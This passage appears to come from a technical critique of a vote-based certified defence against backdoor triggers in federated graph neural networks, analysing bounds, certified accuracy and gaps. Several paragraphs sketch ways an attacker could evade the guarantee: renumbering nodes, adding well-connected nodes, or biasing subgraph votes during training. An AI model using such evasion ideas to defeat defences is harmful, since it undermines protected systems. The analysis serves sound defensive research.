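$$m^*=\left\lfloor\frac{T_y-T_z+\mathbb{1}[y<z]-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Suppose 24 of 30 subgraphs vote for $y$ and 6 for $z$. Switching nine votes from $y$ to $z$ produces a 15–15 tie, so the certified size is 9 if $y$ wins ties and 8 if $z$ does.

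Neither is enough for the triggers in the main experiments. At test time, Yang and colleagues plant a complete subgraph, in which every pair of trigger nodes has an edge. A four-node trigger can change the features of all four nodes and add up to six edges, for a total of up to ten changes. The next table shows how many votes the correct label needs for the guarantee to cover various triggers, assuming two classes and that the correct label wins ties.

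| Trigger | Changes | Votes needed, $T=30$ | Votes needed, $T=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete, 4 nodes | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| complete, 5 nodes | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| random, one local trigger on NCI1 | about 18 | impossible | 43 |
| random, three local triggers on NCI1 | more than 50 | impossible | impossible |

The last two rows use the triggers of Xu and colleagues. Since the certified size can't exceed half of $T$, a guarantee against their combined trigger would need more than 100 subgraphs, but an average molecule has only about 32 edges to divide among them.

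Yang and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight, so nobody can certify a larger size without knowing more about the model. Their proof constructs a model whose prediction flips with one change more than the certified size. In the example with 24 votes to 6, they would choose a model that switches from $y$ to $z$ on exactly ten of the subgraphs, which gives 14 votes to 16.

A real trigger of ten changes would probably do less damage than this. The changes would fall into eight to nine different subgraphs on average, and not every affected subgraph would change its vote. An attacker who knows the hash function could choose nodes so that all ten changes land in different subgraphs, but the guarantee already covers that case.

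### Certified accuracy on clean graphs

Yang and colleagues measured certified accuracy on models backdoored with Opt-GDBA. Certified accuracy at size $m$ is the share of clean test graphs that the vote labels correctly and that have a certified size of at least $m$. Yang and colleagues used 100 random test graphs from each dataset except MUTAG, where they used all 63.

On BITCOIN, certified accuracy at size 13 was 44% with 30 subgraphs and 58% with 50. The largest certifiable size for any graph was 13 with 30 subgraphs and 23 with 50. More subgraphs help because certifying a given size then takes a smaller share of the votes. Size 13 requires at least 28 of 30 votes (93%), but only 38 of 50 (76%).

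On BITCOIN, a model that gave every subgraph the same label would reach 50% certified accuracy at size 13, because its votes would be unanimous and the test set has 110 graphs in each class. The result with 30 subgraphs is below this baseline, and the result with 50 is only eight points above it. With 100 test graphs, chance can shift either result by about five points.

The small size of the graphs makes this a practical concern. An average BITCOIN graph has about 15 nodes and 14 edges. If its features and edges are spread over 50 subgraphs, about 56% of the subgraphs receive no features or edges. These subgraphs contain only unconnected nodes with zeros for features, so they are identical and the model gives them the same label. With two classes, they can decide the vote by themselves. A prediction that hardly depends on the graph's edges and features is easy to certify against changes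 to them.

Certified accuracy can also be much lower than ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues report that the two were close in some cases, even for triggers of size 20, but that the gap was large on MUTAG and PROTEINS. They attribute the gap to the model having trained only on whole graphs, so that it labeled too few subgraphs correctly.

The share of malicious clients and the size of the training trigger made little difference to certified accuracy, apart from a slight drop with 30% malicious clients. This is expected because certified accuracy depends on how the model labels pieces of clean graphs, and the attack barely changes how the model behaves on clean graphs. The defence also gave similar results with different numbers of clients and remained effective when client data were uneven.

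### Training on subgraphs

To make the model better at labelling subgraphs, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on subgraphs of the honest clients' training graphs. They split each graph into 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 subgraphs, took one subgraph from each split and gave it the whole graph's label. This raised certified accuracy substantially on BITCOIN, MUTAG and PROTEINS, whose graphs are small or sparse, but lowered it on DD, COLLAB and RDT-M5K, whose graphs are larger or denser. They suggest that the model has trouble associating a large graph and its much sparser subgraphs with the same label.

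Other results cast some doubt on this explanation. Xia and colleagues found that training on subgraphs greatly improved their guarantees. Li and Wang (2025) found the same with *AGNNCert*, a later defence of the same family, and the benefit was largest on large datasets. On DD, their GCN-based voting classifier was 79% to 81% accurate on clean graphs, compared with 80% for an ordinary GCN. Both groups trained on subgraphs from the beginning, with all the data in one place. The drop that Yang and colleagues saw may therefore come from adding a few subgraphs late in training rather than from the size of the graphs.

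Fine-tuning is also harder to arrange in a real consortium than in an experiment, because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. Yang and colleagues used only honest clients' graphs, but in a consortium a malicious client could join the fine-tuning and label its subgraphs with the target label.

### Results on graphs that carry the trigger

Yang and colleagues also ran the vote on test graphs that Opt-GDBA had successfully attacked. None of these graphs kept the target label, for any number of subgraphs, share of malicious clients or trigger size that they tried. They attribute this to the split, which scatters the trigger so that few or no subgraphs contain enough of it to get the target label, and the rest outvote any that do.

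They call this a certified backdoor accuracy of zero, but unlike the certified size, it is a measurement on one attack's graphs and gives no guarantee for another attack's trigger. For a graph that already carries a trigger, their theorem shows only that the target label wins if it gets the most votes after tie-breaking, so applying it amounts to running the vote and recording the winner.

The vote also restored the correct label on 100% of these graphs in BITCOIN, MUTAG, PROTEINS and DD, 96% in COLLAB and 92% in RDT-M5K. The 100% results follow from the vote rejecting the target label, because those four datasets have only two classes and the other class is the true label. COLLAB and RDT-M5K have more classes, so their results show that the vote usually finds the right one.

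A vote that favours the non-target class by default would produce the same zero. The vote could have this bias if the model assigns nearly empty subgraphs to that class. It would then mislabel many clean graphs of the target class, so its accuracy on clean graphs of that class would help to show whether the defence removes the trigger's effect or just rarely predicts the target.

### What a backdoored model can still do

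The guarantee applies to a finished model, even a backdoored one, but doesn't remove the backdoor. Anyone who runs the model on whole graphs still gets the target label when the trigger is present, and the backdoor carries over if training continues from that model. But a single client can use the vote without help from the server or other clients.

The theorem guarantees that a prediction won't change, but not that it is correct. If a model gives the wrong label to 28 of 30 subgraphs of a clean graph, the vote certifies the wrong label. An attacker who expects the vote could try to cause this by giving sparse subgraphs the target label during training. The model would still behave normally on whole graphs, so testing its clean accuracy without the vote wouldn't reveal the attack.

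Li and Wang designed their defence for clean models and list a related limitation. A poisoned or backdoored model may have a smaller gap between the two leading labels, which would weaken the bound. Yang and colleagues are right that their theorem holds for any model, but the certified size depends on votes that an attacker can influence during training. They tested only Opt-GDBA, which doesn't try to do this.

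A defence that guarantees its predictions against poisoned training has to split the training data too. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) divides each training graph into $S$ subgraphs, trains a separate classifier on each of the $S$ resulting sets and lets the classifiers vote. This would be difficult to transfer to federated learning, because the clients would have to train $S$ shared models and a malicious client would take part in all of them. If that client relabelled a graph before splitting it, every subgraph would presumably carry the false label and so reach every model.

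### Added and renumbered nodes

Yang and colleagues define a trigger's size as the number of changed edges plus the number of nodes with changed features. This doesn't count added nodes, and the proof doesn't cover them. Every subgraph contains all the nodes, so a new node appears in all $T$ subgraphs, even those where it has no edges and only zeros for features. The readout still includes it in those subgraphs, and its final state generally isn't zero because network layers usually add constants to their inputs, so one added node could change every vote.

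Opt-GDBA and the attacks of Xu and colleagues rewire existing nodes, so this gap doesn't affect them. It does matter if a fraudster opens new accounts and links them to existing ones. It also matters for graphs with fewer nodes than the trigger, because Zhang and colleagues' attack replaces the whole graph with the trigger.

GNNCert, by Xia and colleagues, includes a step that could close the gap, which is to remove a node from a subgraph if it has no edges there and its features are blank. If Yang and colleagues' defence did the same, a new node with $k$ edges would appear in at most $k+1$ subgraphs, one for its features and one for each edge. That number would still grow with the number of edges, so a single well-connected node could use up the whole guarantee.

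Li and Wang avoid this problem by treating each edge as two one-way connections and assigning all of a node's outgoing connections to one subgraph. For whole-graph classification, they also remove every node that doesn't belong to the subgraph's group, because isolated nodes would still contribute to the graph's overall representation. An added node then affects at most one subgraph, however many edges it has. Their other version splits only the edges and keeps every node in every subgraph, so it seems to need the same removal step for whole graphs.

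The guarantee also assumes that the existing nodes keep their numbers, because the hash, unlike the network, depends on them. If someone submits the same molecule with its atoms listed in a different order, the edges and features go to different subgraphs and the vote may change. An attacker who supplies the input file could try many orders until one gives the desired label. Sorting the nodes by some property of the graph first wouldn't fully solve this, because a trigger could change the sorted order.

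Voting makes each prediction take about $T$ times as much computation. On PROTEINS, Li and Wang measured about 0.7 seconds to classify the test graphs with an ordinary GCN and 23 to 25 seconds with their voting versions.
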